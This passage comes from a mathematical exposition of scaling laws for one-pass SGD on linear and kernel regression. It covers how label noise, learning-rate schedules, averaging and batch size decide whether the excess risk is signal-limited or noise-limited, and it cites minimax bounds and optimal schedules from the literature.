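except that a logarithmic factor reduces D, because their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals. Each learned direction counts as one parameter and each unlearned direction as (λ_j T)² of one. In the example, direction 20 counts as 0.004 of a parameter. All the directions beyond the tenth add up to about 1.0, which brings the total to 11.

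Lin and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order for Gaussian features, so the error is not a product of loose estimates. Their model has M trainable weights, so the count stops growing at M.

At the end of a well-scheduled run, the excess risk is therefore about

T^(−s) + σ² T^(1/q)/D.

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises, so the best T balances the two, unless the limit on the learning rate keeps T from reaching that value.

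### The older bound for averaged SGD

The same two terms appear in the analysis that Dieuleveut and Bach published a decade earlier. Averaging all the models from a run cancels much of the noise, so their learning rate η can stay constant. With T = ηD, their bound for s up to 2 reads

excess risk ≤ (4σ²/D) × (1 + (cT)^(1/q)) + C T^(−s).

The constant c comes from the upper bound on the eigenvalues, λ_j ≤ c j^(−q), and C depends on the size of the target, measured by the source condition. For s above 1, C also contains a correction that disappears as D grows if the learning rate is well chosen. The bound holds when η is at most 1/(4R²), where R² is the largest value of K(x, x).

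The first term is their variance, and the second is their bias. With σ = c = 1 and the running example's numbers, the variance term is 4 × 11/100,000, or 0.00044.

The proof treats the two kinds of noise separately. It first replaces the random matrix φφᵀ by its average H, which removes the multiplicative noise and leaves a recursion simple enough to solve. The solution gives both main terms. The second half of the proof bounds the distance between the simplified recursion and real SGD.

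They also link SGD to ridge regression, which fits all the data at once but adds a penalty of λ times the squared norm of the weights. Its error has a variance of order σ²λ^(−1/q)/D and a bias of order λ^s, again for s up to 2. Setting λ = 1/T reproduces both terms of SGD's error, so stopping SGD at intrinsic time T has roughly the same effect as a ridge penalty with that λ. The number of learned directions, T^(1/q), also matches the effective dimension that Caponnetto and De Vito use.

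The functional scaling law also describes the current model at every step, for any schedule within the stability limit, and bounds the risk from below as well as from above, but it needs stronger assumptions.

### What the assumptions buy

Besides the two power laws, the derivation assumes that the features are hypercontractive, so their second moments control their fourth moments. This means that for any two weighted sums of features, the mean of the product of their squares equals the product of their mean squares, up to constant factors. For Gaussian features with mean zero, the ratio of the first quantity to the second always lies between 1 and 3. Hypercontractivity makes the multiplicative noise proportional to both the excess risk and the curvature, so one number, E, describes its strength in every direction.

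The waves on the circle fail this condition. Adding up enough of them produces a narrow spike, and the fourth moment of a spike is far larger than the square of its mean square. The theorem behind the functional scaling law therefore doesn't cover the circle examples, even though their exponents are easy to calculate. Dieuleveut and Bach's bound does cover them, because it needs only a finite R². The bound also holds when the label noise depends on the input, as long as the noise doesn't become too strong where the features are large.

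Constant label noise means that σ stays fixed as D grows. The bracket S(t_i) + σ² is then of the same order as σ² throughout training, so the noise term depends only on the kernel and the schedule, not the target. If σ were tiny, a run could look noiseless until the data budget became large.

The third assumption replaces SGD's discrete steps with continuous motion. Li and colleagues analyse a stochastic differential equation in which the weights drift down the average gradient while Gaussian noise perturbs them. This gives an exact equation for the mean squared error in each direction. However, the drift in this model cannot overshoot, so the model limits only the ratio η/B. Real SGD also diverges when η exceeds 2/λ_1, even with batches large enough to remove the noise, so the limit on η itself has to be derived from the discrete algorithm.

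There is good evidence that the continuous model is accurate below that ceiling. In simulations for their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues ran ordinary SGD for 10,000 steps with batch size 1, 128 features and σ = 3. They varied s from 0.5 to 1 and q from 1.5 to 5, averaging 200 runs per setting. The functional scaling law closely matched the average risk under several schedules. They fitted three constants to each curve, one for the signal and one for each kind of noise, so the agreement supports the law's shape but not its absolute level. Lin and colleagues prove their bounds directly for discrete SGD, and Li and colleagues do the same in their 2026 paper for schedules that decay as a power of the remaining training time.

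Every ≈ in the derivation omits a constant factor. Ignoring these constants makes it possible to sum the rounds of secondary noise and to treat all hypercontractive features alike, without changing the exponents. But it limits what the formulas can predict about a particular run. For the step function's energies, taken as exactly j^(−2), with q = 4 and t = 10^4, the simple estimate of the signal term is 0.1, while the full sum, with the factor ½ restored, gives an excess risk of about 0.038. The constants also affect the data budget at which one error overtakes the other, so the exponents alone don't determine it.

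## When does noise limit the risk, and when does signal?

With batch size 1 and label noise of constant size, a well-scheduled run on D samples ends with an excess risk of about

T^(−s) + T^(1/q)/D,

where T is the total intrinsic time, which the learning rate controls. The two regimes differ in whether SGD can reach the best T without diverging.

### Balancing the two terms

The signal term falls as T grows and the noise term rises, so their sum is smallest near the point where they are equal. Setting T^(−s) = T^(1/q)/D and solving for T gives

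T* = D^(1/(s+1/q)).

Each term then equals (T*)^(−s), so the excess risk is of order

D^(−s/(s+1/q)) = D^(−sq/(sq+1)).

Using calculus to find the exact minimum changes only the constant. At that minimum, the noise term is sq times the signal term, so with s = 1 and q = 4, noise makes up four fifths of the risk. This share doesn't depend on D, so both terms fall at the same rate however large the data budget becomes.

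In the earlier example with q = 4, D = 100,000 and T = 10^4, the signal and noise terms balance if the target has s = 1, because each is then about 10^(−4).

Covering an intrinsic time of T* in D steps takes an average learning rate of

T*/D = D^(−(s−1+1/q)/(s+1/q)).

The best peak learning rate scales as the same power of D as the best average, because the peak is a fixed multiple of the average for any schedule of fixed shape. With s = 1 and q = 4, the best peak scales as D^(−0.2), so it is about four times lower with a thousand times more data. Using this rule requires knowing the data budget before training starts.

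Dieuleveut and Bach checked the rule on their circle problem with q = 2 and s = 3/2, for which it predicts a best learning rate proportional to D^(−0.5). For each of a range of sample sizes up to about 3,000, they tried many constant learning rates and kept the one with the lowest average error over 30 independent samples. On a log-log plot, the best rate against sample size had a slope of −0.51.

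A learning rate that is wrong by a constant factor raises the risk by only a constant factor. In the two-term formula with s = 1 and q = 4, a rate ten times too high multiplies the risk by 1.44, provided that SGD remains stable, and a rate ten times too low multiplies it by about 2.5. Keeping the same learning rate for every data budget is a more serious mistake, because T then grows in proportion to D and the noise term falls only as D^(−(1−1/q)). The exponent drops from 0.8 to 0.75 in this example, and from 0.75 to 0.5 in the problem that Dieuleveut and Bach used for their check.

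### The stability ceiling

The exponent of the best learning rate changes sign at s = 1 − 1/q. When s is above this value, the best rate shrinks as D grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed upper limit. When s is below it, the formula gives a learning rate that grows with D, which would make SGD diverge.

The ceiling on the learning rate depends on the features but not on the data budget D. Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the excess risk stays bounded if every learning rate is below 1/(2C × the sum of the eigenvalues), where C is the constant in the hypercontractivity condition. For Gaussian features with eigenvalues exactly j^(−4), C is 3 and the sum is 1.08, so learning rates up to about 0.15 are safe. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so SGD may remain stable somewhat above this value.

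With s = 0.3 and q = 4, and again with D = 100,000, the two terms would balance at an intrinsic time T of about 1.2 billion, which requires an average learning rate of about 12,000. If the learning rate is capped at 1, T can be at most 100,000. At that T, the signal term is 0.03 and the noise term is 0.0002.

In general, the ceiling limits T to a constant times D. At that limit,

- the signal term is about D^(−s)
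- the noise term is about D^(−(1−1/q)).

Since s is below 1 − 1/q, the noise term falls faster than the signal term, and the excess risk is of order D^(−s). For s = 0.3 and q = 4, the noise term falls as D^(−0.75), while the excess risk falls as D^(−0.3). A lower learning rate would reduce noise that is already negligible and leave more of the target unlearned.

Dieuleveut and Bach explain the same limit through ridge regression, whose penalty λ plays the role of 1/T. In this region ridge regression can still reach the best possible rate, but only if λ shrinks faster than 1/D. To do the same, one-pass SGD would need its intrinsic time T to grow faster than D.

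In the noise-limited regime, the risk depends on the label-noise variance σ² and the data budget D only through the ratio σ²/D, so halving the variance reduces the risk as much as doubling the data. With s = 1 and q = 4, either change divides the risk by 1.7. In the signal-limited regime, reducing the label noise does not change the leading term of the risk, but doubling the stability ceiling would divide that term by 2^s, which is about 1.2 for s = 0.3. A higher ceiling makes no difference in the noise-limited regime once D is large.

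### Where the two rates meet

The noise-limited exponent is s divided by s + 1/q, and the signal-limited exponent is s itself. Both cases fit into one formula:

γ = s / max(1, s + 1/q).

At the boundary, where s + 1/q = 1, the two exponents are equal, and the signal and noise terms are of the same order even with the learning rate at the ceiling. Li and colleagues note that the best learning rate is then a constant, so whether it lies above or below the ceiling depends on details that the exponents do not capture.

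Below the boundary, raising s by 0.01 raises γ by 0.01. Just above it, the same change raises γ by only 0.01/q, or 0.0025 for q = 4. Making the target easier therefore raises γ much less once noise limits the risk.

The table gives the exponents for the two problems with q = 4 discussed above and for the circle targets. The learning rate is the best peak rate, up to a constant.

| Problem | q | s | s + 1/q | Learning rate | Signal term | Noise term | γ |
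|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.3 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.55 | constant | D^(−0.3) | D^(−0.75) | 0.3 |
| s = 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.25 | D^(−0.2) | D^(−0.8) | D^(−0.8) | 0.8 |
| Step | 4 | 1/4 | 0.5 | constant | D^(−0.25) | D^(−0.75) | 0.25 |
| Step | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | constant | D^(−0.5) | D^(−0.5) | 0.5 |
| Step | 1.5 | 2/3 | 1.33 | D^(−0.25) | D^(−0.5) | D^(−0.5) | 0.5 |
| Triangle wave | 4 | 3/4 | 1 | constant | D^(−0.75) | D^(−0.75) | 0.75 |
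| Triangle wave | 2 | 3/2 | 2 | D^(−0.5) | D^(−0.75) | D^(−0.75) | 0.75 |
| Second derivative jumps | 4 | 5/4 | 1.5 | D^(−0.33) | D^(−0.83) | D^(−0.83) | 0.83 |

### When a higher-capacity kernel helps

In the three rows for the step function, only the kernel changes. Lowering q from 4 to 2 raises the exponent from 0.25 to 0.5, but lowering q further to 1.5 leaves the exponent at 0.5.

For any target on the circle, the noise-limited exponent sq/(sq+1) depends only on the product sq, which the target determines. The signal-limited exponent is s = sq/q, so it rises as q falls. A higher-capacity kernel, which has a smaller q, therefore improves the exponent only while the task is signal-limited, until q falls to 1 + sq.

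The number of directions that SGD learns explains why. In the signal-limited regime, T is about D, so SGD learns about D^(1/q) directions, and a smaller q lets it learn more. In the noise-limited regime, it learns (T*)^(1/q) = D^(1/(sq+1)) directions, whatever the value of q. A higher-capacity kernel lets SGD learn the same directions in less intrinsic time, so the best learning rate is lower. For the triangle wave, the best learning rate falls from a constant at q = 4 to D^(−0.5) at q = 2, while γ remains 0.75.

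When s is held fixed, the smaller kernel looks better only because raising q also makes the target smoother. For s = 1, raising q from 2 to 4 increases the exponent from 0.67 to 0.8, but it also makes the target's energies fall as j^(−5) instead of j^(−3).

### What no method can beat

These rates are the minimum of a formula, and the formula describes SGD. Lower bounds show how far the limits extend beyond it.

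The noise-limited rate is also the minimax rate, the best worst-case rate that any estimator can reach from D samples. However much computation an estimator uses, its expected excess risk is at least a constant times D^(−sq/(sq+1)) on some problem with exponents s and q. Caponnetto and De Vito proved a version of this lower bound for s between 1 and 2. Wu and colleagues present a version that holds for every source exponent, so it applies to both regimes.

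A rough count explains the exponent. If every direction is rescaled to unit size, D noisy labels determine the target's coefficient in each direction only up to a squared error of about σ²/D. Where the target's energy is below this, no method can reliably tell whether the coefficient is positive or negative. With σ = 1, the energies j^(−(1+sq)) drop below 1/D at about j = D^(1/(sq+1)). The directions before this point contribute an error of about 1/D each, or D^(−sq/(sq+1)) in total, and the energy beyond it is of the same order.

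In the noise-limited regime, well-tuned SGD learns about D^(1/(sq+1)) directions, which is about as many as the labels can resolve. In the signal-limited regime, it learns fewer. For example, with s = 0.3, q = 4 and a million samples, the labels can resolve about 530 directions, but SGD learns only about 30.

### What one-pass SGD cannot beat

Below the boundary, the minimax bound does not rule out a learning-rate schedule that improves on D^(−s). Li and colleagues proved that no schedule can do so for one-pass SGD, as long as the learning rates stay below a constant. Other methods, including SignSGD, can do better on some of these problems.

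The proof assumes only that gradient noise has mean zero given the current weights. A step with learning rate η then multiplies the mean squared error in direction j by (1 − ηλ_j)² and adds a nonnegative variance. Noise therefore cannot reduce the error, so the noiseless calculation gives a lower bound.

Now suppose the whole target lies in one direction that SGD has barely begun to learn, with an eigenvalue λ of about 1/(1 + T). Let its energy there be λ^s, the largest value the source condition allows. By the end of the run, λT is at most 1, so at least e^(−4), or about 2%, of the initial risk remains. The excess risk is therefore at least a constant times T^(−s). Since T cannot exceed the ceiling times D, the excess risk is also at least a constant times D^(−s).

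This target changes with D, because a longer run requires a weaker direction. A single fixed target gives the same rate if its energies follow the two-sided power law. The same inequality then applies to every direction with an eigenvalue below 1/T, and these directions together hold an energy of about T^(−s). Averaging the models from a run doesn't avoid the bound, because the earlier models have trained for even less intrinsic time.

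The argument works for every s, but above the boundary the minimax bound is stronger.

Researchers had long believed that SGD could not beat D^(−s) on hard tasks, mainly because the best upper bounds only reached that rate. Wu and colleagues also proved a lower bound in 2026, which they describe as the first formal proof of this limit. Their bound covers the final model under a schedule that cuts the learning rate geometrically at regular intervals, and matches D^(−s) up to logarithmic factors. The bound by Li and colleagues covers any schedule below the ceiling and has no logarithmic factors.

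### SGD variants that reach the rates

Dieuleveut and Bach obtained both rates for averaged SGD by inserting the best learning rate into their bound. This learning rate is the power of D given above in the noise-limited regime and is independent of D in the signal-limited regime.

Their simulations include a signal-limited case, a sawtooth on the circle with q = 4 and s = 1/4. The predicted exponent is 0.25, and they measured 0.29. They also ran an earlier version of averaged SGD whose learning rate ignores the decay of the eigenvalues and shrinks as D^(−0.2) on this problem. Its predicted exponent is 0.2, and they measured 0.21. Lowering the learning rate as the data grow therefore slowed progress on this task, as the theory predicts for the signal-limited regime.

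Averaging all the models is a disadvantage when the target is very smooth. Without noise, the error in a direction with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−λt), but its average over the whole run is about 1/(λT). Even the direction with the largest eigenvalue contributes about T^(−2) to the risk, because the average still includes models from the start of training. The bias cannot fall faster than T^(−2), so extra smoothness stops helping at s = 2.

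Mücke, Neu and Rosasco (2019), in *Beating SGD Saturation with Tail-Averaging and Minibatching*, removed this limit by averaging only the last part of the run, such as the second half. By then, SGD has removed nearly all the initial error in the strong directions. They proved the minimax rate for every s of at least 1, using the same power of D for the learning rate. In a simulation with q = 2 and 10,000 samples, the two kinds of averaging performed similarly on rougher targets. As the target became smoother, the error of full averaging levelled off, while the error of tail averaging kept falling. Their theorem requires the target to belong to the kernel's function space, so it doesn't cover the signal-limited regime.

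People usually keep the final model rather than an average. Earlier theorems for the final model contain logarithmic factors that can be large. For example, Wu and colleagues' bound for the schedule they analyse has D/log D in place of D, which makes it about eight times larger when s = 1, q = 4 and there are a million samples.

Li and colleagues removed the logarithms with a schedule that falls smoothly to zero:

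η_k = η_0 (1 − k/D)^p.

In the noise-limited regime, if η_0 is set to the power of D derived above and p > q − 1, the expected excess risk of the final model is at most a constant times D^(−sq/(sq+1)). In the signal-limited regime, if η_0 is a small constant and p > s/(1 − s), the bound is a constant times D^(−s). For q = 4, a noise-limited task with s = 1 requires p > 3, while a signal-limited task with s = 0.3 requires only p > 0.43. The signal-limited task allows a much slower decay because its noise term can grow before it affects the rate. Some common schedules decay too slowly to reach the noise-limited rate.

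The theorem assumes only the one-sided source and capacity conditions, but it needs hypercontractive features, so it leaves out the waves on the circle.

### When the labels are nearly clean

The rates apply when D is large enough, and the label noise affects how large that is. If σ² is much smaller than 1, the functional scaling law suggests that a noise-limited task will behave like a signal-limited one over a long range of data budgets. The following calculation uses that law, with all constants ignored.

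With the noise variance restored, the quantity to minimise is T^(−s) + σ²T^(1/q)/D, where T can be at most about D. The two terms balance at T = (D/σ²)^(1/(s+1/q)). When σ² is small, this value exceeds D at first, so even a noise-limited task needs the highest stable learning rate. The minimum is approximately

D^(−s) + (σ²/D)^(sq/(sq+1)).

On a noise-limited task the first term falls faster, so it dominates only at small D. The terms are equal when

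D ≈ (σ²)^(−1/(s−1+1/q)).

For s = 1 and q = 4, the exponent in this formula is −4, so the crossover comes at about 10^8 samples when σ² = 0.01 and at about 10,000 when σ² = 0.1. With σ² = 0.01, an experiment with fewer than about 10^8 samples would show a slope of 1 on a log-log plot, and only one with many more would show the predicted 0.8.

The number of samples at the crossover grows rapidly as a task approaches the boundary. For s = 0.8 and q = 4, just above the boundary at 0.75, the same noise variance of 0.01 puts the crossover at 10^40 samples, so no experiment could reach the noise-limited slope.

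The crossover also depends on the constants. With s = 1 and q = 4, lowering the stability ceiling from 1 to 0.25 multiplies the crossover by 4^5, or 1,024. Even with σ² = 1, the first thousand or so samples could then show the signal-limited slope. This is a reason for caution with small experiments, but the calculation doesn't reliably estimate where the slope changes.

The bound for averaged SGD supports the calculation, because its variance term is also proportional to σ². Wu and colleagues' bounds for the final model are less informative here, because the upper bound adds the target's mean square to σ² in the noise term and the lower bound does not. If the target's mean square is 1 and σ² is 0.01, the two noise terms differ by a factor of about 100.

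The calculation also ignores multiplicative noise, which is safe for s below 2 − 1/q.

Label noise can dominate the gradient noise long before it limits the risk. Wang and colleagues, analyzing SignSGD, call training "label-noise-dominated" when the excess risk is at most of order σ². In the example with s = 1, q = 4 and σ² = 0.01, the excess risk falls to that level after about 100 samples. Between then and 10^8 samples, label noise is the main source of gradient noise, but most of the excess risk still comes from the unlearned part of the target.

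Very noisy labels have the reverse effect on a signal-limited task. With s = 0.3, q = 4 and σ² = 100, the second term of the minimum is larger until D reaches about 28,000. Up to that point, lowering the learning rate reduces the risk, and the slope is 0.545. Beyond it, the best learning rate is the highest stable one, and the slope falls to 0.3.

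## How does the learning-rate schedule change the exponent?

The exponents s and sq/(sq+1) assume a schedule that leaves a noise term of only about T^(1/q)/D at the end of the run. Some schedules leave much more noise, which can lower the exponent. The calculations below assume label noise of constant size and batch size 1, so D is also the number of steps.

### A constant learning rate

With a constant learning rate η, the intrinsic time is T = ηD. The noise from one step starts to fade only after an intrinsic time of about 1, or 1/η steps. Each of the last 1/η steps adds noise of size η², so together they contribute about η. Earlier steps change this total only by a constant factor, so the noise term is about η, or T/D, however long the run lasts.

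The excess risk is then about T^(−s) + T/D. The two terms balance at T = D^(1/(s+1)), which gives a rate of

D^(−s/(s+1)).

Li and colleagues (2025) derived this rate, which holds for every s and doesn't depend on q. The best learning rate is also of order D^(−s/(s+1)), so it always shrinks as D grows and eventually falls below the stability ceiling. The best run therefore balances signal against noise, and the signal-limited regime does not arise.

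With q = 4, a constant learning rate lowers the exponent from 0.8 to 0.5 when s = 1, and from 0.3 to 0.23 when s = 0.3. For s = 1, a thousandfold increase in data then divides the risk by 32 instead of 251.

### How the schedule ends

People usually fix the shape of a learning-rate schedule and tune only its peak. The learning rate is then the peak multiplied by a fixed function of x, the fraction of the run completed. Li and colleagues (2026) call these fractional schedules. They used the functional scaling law to prove that the shape affects the exponent only through its behaviour near x = 1. Suppose the shape ends like (1 − x)^p, where p = 0 means the learning rate does not fall to zero.

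The intrinsic time still to come is then about T(1 − x)^(p+1). It drops to 1 when 1 − x is about T^(−1/(p+1)), and the learning rate at that point is about

(T/D)(1 − x)^p = T^(1/(p+1))/D.

Noise that enters after this point stays almost intact and contributes about that much to the risk. Older noise contributes T^(1/q)/D, as before. The larger contribution dominates, so

noise term ≈ T^(1/α)/D, with α = min(q, p+1).

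If q = p + 1 exactly, there is an extra factor of log T. The rest of the calculation is unchanged, with α in place of q in both the rate and the boundary:

- if s is at least 1 − 1/α, the excess risk falls as D^(−sα/(sα+1)), with a logarithmic factor when q = p + 1
- if s is smaller, it falls as D^(−s).

A constant learning rate has α = 1, which puts the boundary at s = 0 and gives the rate derived above.

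| Schedule | Shape | p | α | Best rate for every s if | For larger q, best rate only if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 1 | never | never |
| Linear | 1 − x | 1 | min(q, 2) | q < 2 | s ≤ 1/2 |
| 1-sqrt | 1 − √x | 1 | min(q, 2) | q < 2 | s ≤ 1/2 |
| Cosine | (1 + cos πx)/2 | 2 | min(q, 3) | q < 3 | s ≤ 2/3 |
| Power decay | (1 − x)^p | p | min(q, p+1) | q < p + 1 | s ≤ p/(p+1) |

The 1-sqrt schedule drops steeply at the start, but near the end it is about half of the linear schedule, 1 − x, so it has the same exponent as linear decay. Cosine decay flattens out as it approaches zero, so SGD takes more steps at very low learning rates.

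A schedule that ends at a fixed fraction of its peak, such as a tenth, has p = 0 however steeply it falls before then. It leaves less noise than a constant schedule with the same peak, but by the same rule its exponent is no better once D is large.

### Capacity saturation

When s = 0.8 and q = 5, the problem lies on the original boundary, since 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A schedule that ends too slowly lowers α, which moves the boundary down and makes the problem noise-limited.

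| Schedule | α | Exponent | Best peak learning rate | A thousand times the data divides risk by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power decay, p = 4.2 | 5 | 0.80 | constant | 251 |
| Cosine | 3 | 0.71 | D^(−0.12) | 131 |
| Linear | 2 | 0.62 | D^(−0.23) | 70 |
| Constant | 1 | 0.44 | D^(−0.44) | 22 |

In simulations of this problem, Li and colleagues found that power decay and cosine decay followed their predicted rates.

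At a fixed s, raising q normally improves the noise-limited exponent, but with cosine decay the improvement stops at q = 3. This effect has been called "schedule-induced capacity saturation". For s = 0.8, the exponent is 0.62 at q = 2 and 0.71 at any q above 3.

For a fixed target, raising q lowers s, so under cosine decay the exponent falls once q exceeds 3 instead of levelling off. With sq = 3, the exponent is 0.75 for q below 3 but 0.69 at q = 4, where the best schedule still gives 0.75. A higher-capacity kernel can therefore compensate for a schedule that ends too slowly.

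### Exponential decay and warmup–stable–decay

Before working out this rule, Li and colleagues had compared three schedules in their 2025 paper. One is exponential decay, which multiplies the learning rate by the same factor at every step until it reaches 1/D of its peak. Another is a warmup–stable–decay (WSD) schedule, which normally raises the learning rate briefly, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it near the end. Their version omits the warmup and uses exponential decay for the last phase.

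| Schedule | Noise-limited, s ≥ 1 − 1/q | Signal-limited, s < 1 − 1/q |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | D^(−s/(s+1)) | D^(−s/(s+1)) |
| Exponential decay | (D/log D)^(−sq/(sq+1)) | (D/log D)^(−s) |
| WSD | D^(−sq/(sq+1)) (log D)^((sq−s)/(sq+1)) | D^(−s) |

The min(q, p+1) rule does not apply to exponential decay to 1/D of the peak, because the schedule's shape changes with D, dropping more steeply in longer runs. The average learning rate is about 1/log D of the peak, so the intrinsic time is about a factor of log D shorter than with a constant schedule.

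WSD's plateau recovers that intrinsic time, which removes the logarithm from the signal-limited rate. In the noise-limited regime, WSD's exponential phase still adds a logarithmic factor to the noise. With s = 1, q = 4 and a million samples, this factor is about 8 for exponential decay and 5 for WSD.

### The best possible schedule

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gave the lower bound T^(1/q)/D on the noise term, also gives the schedule that attains it. With φ(τ) again standing for the learning rate at intrinsic time τ, the inequality becomes an equality when K(T − τ)φ(τ) is proportional to 1/φ(τ). The best learning rate for a given T is therefore

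φ(τ) ∝ K(T − τ)^(−1/2) ≈ (T − τ)^(1−1/(2q)).

To express this in steps, let R = T − τ be the intrinsic time remaining. Each step reduces R by the learning rate, so R falls at a speed proportional to R^(1−1/(2q)). This means that R^(1/(2q)) falls in a straight line, from T^(1/(2q)) at the start to zero at the end. Hence R = T(1 − x)^(2q), and the learning rate is

η = (2qT/D)(1 − x)^(2q−1).

The learning rate decays cubically for q = 2 and as a seventh power for q = 4. When q = 4, the learning rate halfway through the run is 1/128 of its peak and only 1/256 of the intrinsic time remains, so SGD uses the second half of its samples almost entirely to remove noise.

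Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, independently derived the same schedule using optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time. The formula for the noise term does not depend explicitly on the step number, so by Noether's theorem some quantity must stay constant throughout the best run. That quantity is η²K(R), the amount a step contributes to the final noise term. Every step under the best schedule therefore leaves the same amount of noise in the final model. Later steps must be smaller because SGD has less time to remove the noise they add.

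They also numerically optimized the learning rate at every step, using an exact recursion for the expected loss with 500 features. For s = 1.25 and q = 2, the optimized schedules matched the predicted shape. The fitted exponents agreed with the predictions of 0.71 for the best schedule and 0.56 for the best constant learning rate.

### When the decay should begin

The exponent 2q − 1 comes from the forgetting kernel and does not depend on the target. The target affects how much intrinsic time SGD needs, and therefore the best peak learning rate. In the noise-limited regime with large D, this peak is below the stability ceiling, so the learning rate can follow the power decay from the first step.

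In the signal-limited regime, where the ceiling limits the peak learning rate, the best schedule stays at the ceiling for most of the run, then follows the power decay with exponent 2q − 1. This is a WSD schedule without the warmup. The learning rate never rises, because swapping a low early rate with a higher later one, over equal stretches of intrinsic time, would reduce the noise without changing T or D.

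Li and colleagues (2026) and Bordelon and Mori both calculated how long the decay should last. If it takes up a fraction r of the run, SGD loses intrinsic time in proportion to r, which raises the signal term by about rD^(−s). The remaining noise is about (rD)^(−(1−1/q)). The sum of these two costs is smallest when

r ≈ D^(−(1−1/q−s)/(2−1/q)).

For s = 0.3 and q = 4, this is D^(−0.26). With a thousand times more data, the decay lasts about 170 times as many steps but takes up only about a sixth as large a fraction of the run. Near the boundary, the fraction hardly shrinks. At s = 0.7, for example, a thousand times more data reduces it by only about 18%, so a long plateau may not appear at any realistic data budget.

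Li and colleagues (2025) give a different power because they look for the shortest decay that preserves the rate D^(−s). For s = 0.3 and q = 4, that decay takes up a fraction of about D^(−0.6) log D of the run. Ignoring constants, this is 0.3% of the run at a million samples, compared with 3% for the fraction that minimises the risk.

### Why the exact shape hardly matters

The plateau improves the risk only by a constant factor. With q = 4, a seventh-power decay from the first step covers an eighth of the intrinsic time of a constant schedule with the same peak. For s = 0.3, this multiplies the signal term by 8^0.3, or about 1.9. Linear and cosine decay cover half the intrinsic time, which multiplies the signal term by only about 1.2, and all three schedules reach the exponent 0.3.

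In the noise-limited regime, any shape that ends with p > q − 1 gives the best exponent, and the cost of using the wrong p can be calculated. If the forgetting kernel is an exact power law, integrating it against the schedule (1 − x)^p gives

noise term = [q(p+1)²/(p+1−q)] × σ²T^(1/q)/D.

The bracket is smallest at p + 1 = 2q, which confirms the optimal exponent. For q = 4, it is 64 at the optimum p = 7, 72 at p = 5 and 100 at p = 4. With s = 1 and the peak retuned, p = 5 gives an excess risk about 10% above the minimum, and p = 4 gives one 43% above it. At p = 3 the bracket becomes infinite, and the noise term gains its logarithmic factor.

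The peak learning rate matters more. Bordelon and Mori showed that a fractional schedule reaches the best exponent only if its peak scales with the right power of D.

### Schedules fixed in absolute steps

All the schedules that reach the best rates depend on the data budget D, so the person training the model must know D in advance. A classical alternative sets the learning rate at step k to η_0(1 + k)^(−a), with a fixed a between 0 and 1. This schedule doesn't depend on D unless η_0 does.

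After D steps, the total intrinsic time T is about η_0D^(1−a) and the last learning rate is about η_0D^(−a), which is T/D. The last steps contribute noise of at least the same order as the last learning rate, so the noise term is at least about T/D, as with a constant learning rate, and the excess risk cannot fall faster than D^(−s/(s+1)). Changing a only changes T, which changing η_0 can also do.

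Bordelon and Mori found that the best power-law schedule reaches this rate. For s up to 2 − 1/q, it can do so with a = s/(s+1) and without retuning η_0. But a constant learning rate must be retuned for each data budget to reach the same exponent.

Li and colleagues (2026) extended the barrier to every fixed profile that never increases, even if its overall scale is retuned for each D. Such a profile could beat D^(−s/(s+1)) at all large budgets only if its last learning rate were very small compared with the sum of all its learning rates so far. The ratio of the two is the speed at which the logarithm of the sum grows. If this ratio falls faster than 1/D by some power of D, the logarithm stops growing and so does the intrinsic time, so SGD would never finish learning the target. A profile can still do better at particular budgets, for example just after a sharp drop in the learning rate, but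 it cannot do so consistently as D grows.

### How averaging gets round the barrier

The barrier applies to the final model because its noise term is at least about as large as the last learning rate. Averaging many recent models cancels most of the noise from recent steps, so the noise term is again T^(1/q)/D even if the learning rate never decays, as in the older bound for averaged SGD.

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, used this to find schedules that do not depend on D. For s up to 1 − 1/q, they cite a result by Zhang and colleagues from 2024: a constant learning rate with averaging gives D^(−s), up to logarithmic factors. For s between 1 − 1/q and 2 − 1/q, they proved that averaging also gives the minimax exponent, again up to logarithmic factors, if the learning rate at step k is proportional to

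k^(−γ), with γ = 1 − q/(1+sq).

With this choice, the intrinsic time after k steps is about k^(1−γ), which is the best T for a data budget of k samples. A single run therefore has the right intrinsic time wherever it stops. For s = 1 and q = 4, γ is 0.2 and the excess risk of the averaged model falls as D^(−0.8), up to logarithmic factors. The final model of the same run has a noise term of about D^(−0.2), so without averaging this schedule would do much worse than a well-tuned constant learning rate.

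The proof assumes Gaussian features and a target whose mean square is at most of the order of the label-noise variance. Dieuleveut and Bach had also analysed averaged SGD without a known data budget, but their bounds for that case were only asymptotic. In the noise-limited regime, choosing γ still requires knowing s and q. In the signal-limited regime, the constant learning rate must stay below the stability ceiling, but it does not depend on s, q or the data budget.

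## How does batch size move a task from one regime to the other?

Most of the rates so far assume that SGD processes one sample per step. In practice, people use larger batches because hardware can process the examples in a batch in parallel but must run steps one after another. With a fixed data budget D, a run with batch size B takes only D/B steps, and since the stability ceiling caps the learning rate, its intrinsic time T can be at most about D/B.

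For a given T and D, the noise term doesn't depend on the batch size, so with good decay the excess risk is still about

T^(−s) + T^(1/q)/D,

and a larger batch only lowers the limit on T from D to D/B.

### The critical batch size

In the noise-limited regime, the two terms balance at T* = D^(1/(s+1/q)). SGD can reach this intrinsic time only if D/B is at least T*, which means

B ≤ D^(1−1/(s+1/q)).

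The critical batch size is the largest batch size that keeps the small-batch risk at a fixed data budget. In their SignSGD paper, Wang and colleagues require the best risk at batch size B, after retuning the schedule, to be within a fixed factor of the best risk at batch size 1. They prove that the critical batch size grows as the power of D given above for noise-limited tasks and stays constant for signal-limited ones.

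Above the critical batch size, the lowest achievable risk is about (D/B)^(−s). No schedule can improve on this order, because noise cannot reduce the error and T cannot exceed about D/B. The learning rate is at its ceiling and the signal term is larger than the noise term, so a task that was noise-limited at smaller batch sizes becomes signal-limited.

If a task is already signal-limited at batch size 1, its learning rate starts at the ceiling and can't increase with the batch size. Each doubling of the batch then halves T, which multiplies the leading term of the risk by 2^s, or about 1.23 for s = 0.3.

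If the batch size grows with the data budget as B = D^b, the boundary between the regimes moves from s = 1 − 1/q to

s = 1/(1−b) − 1/q.

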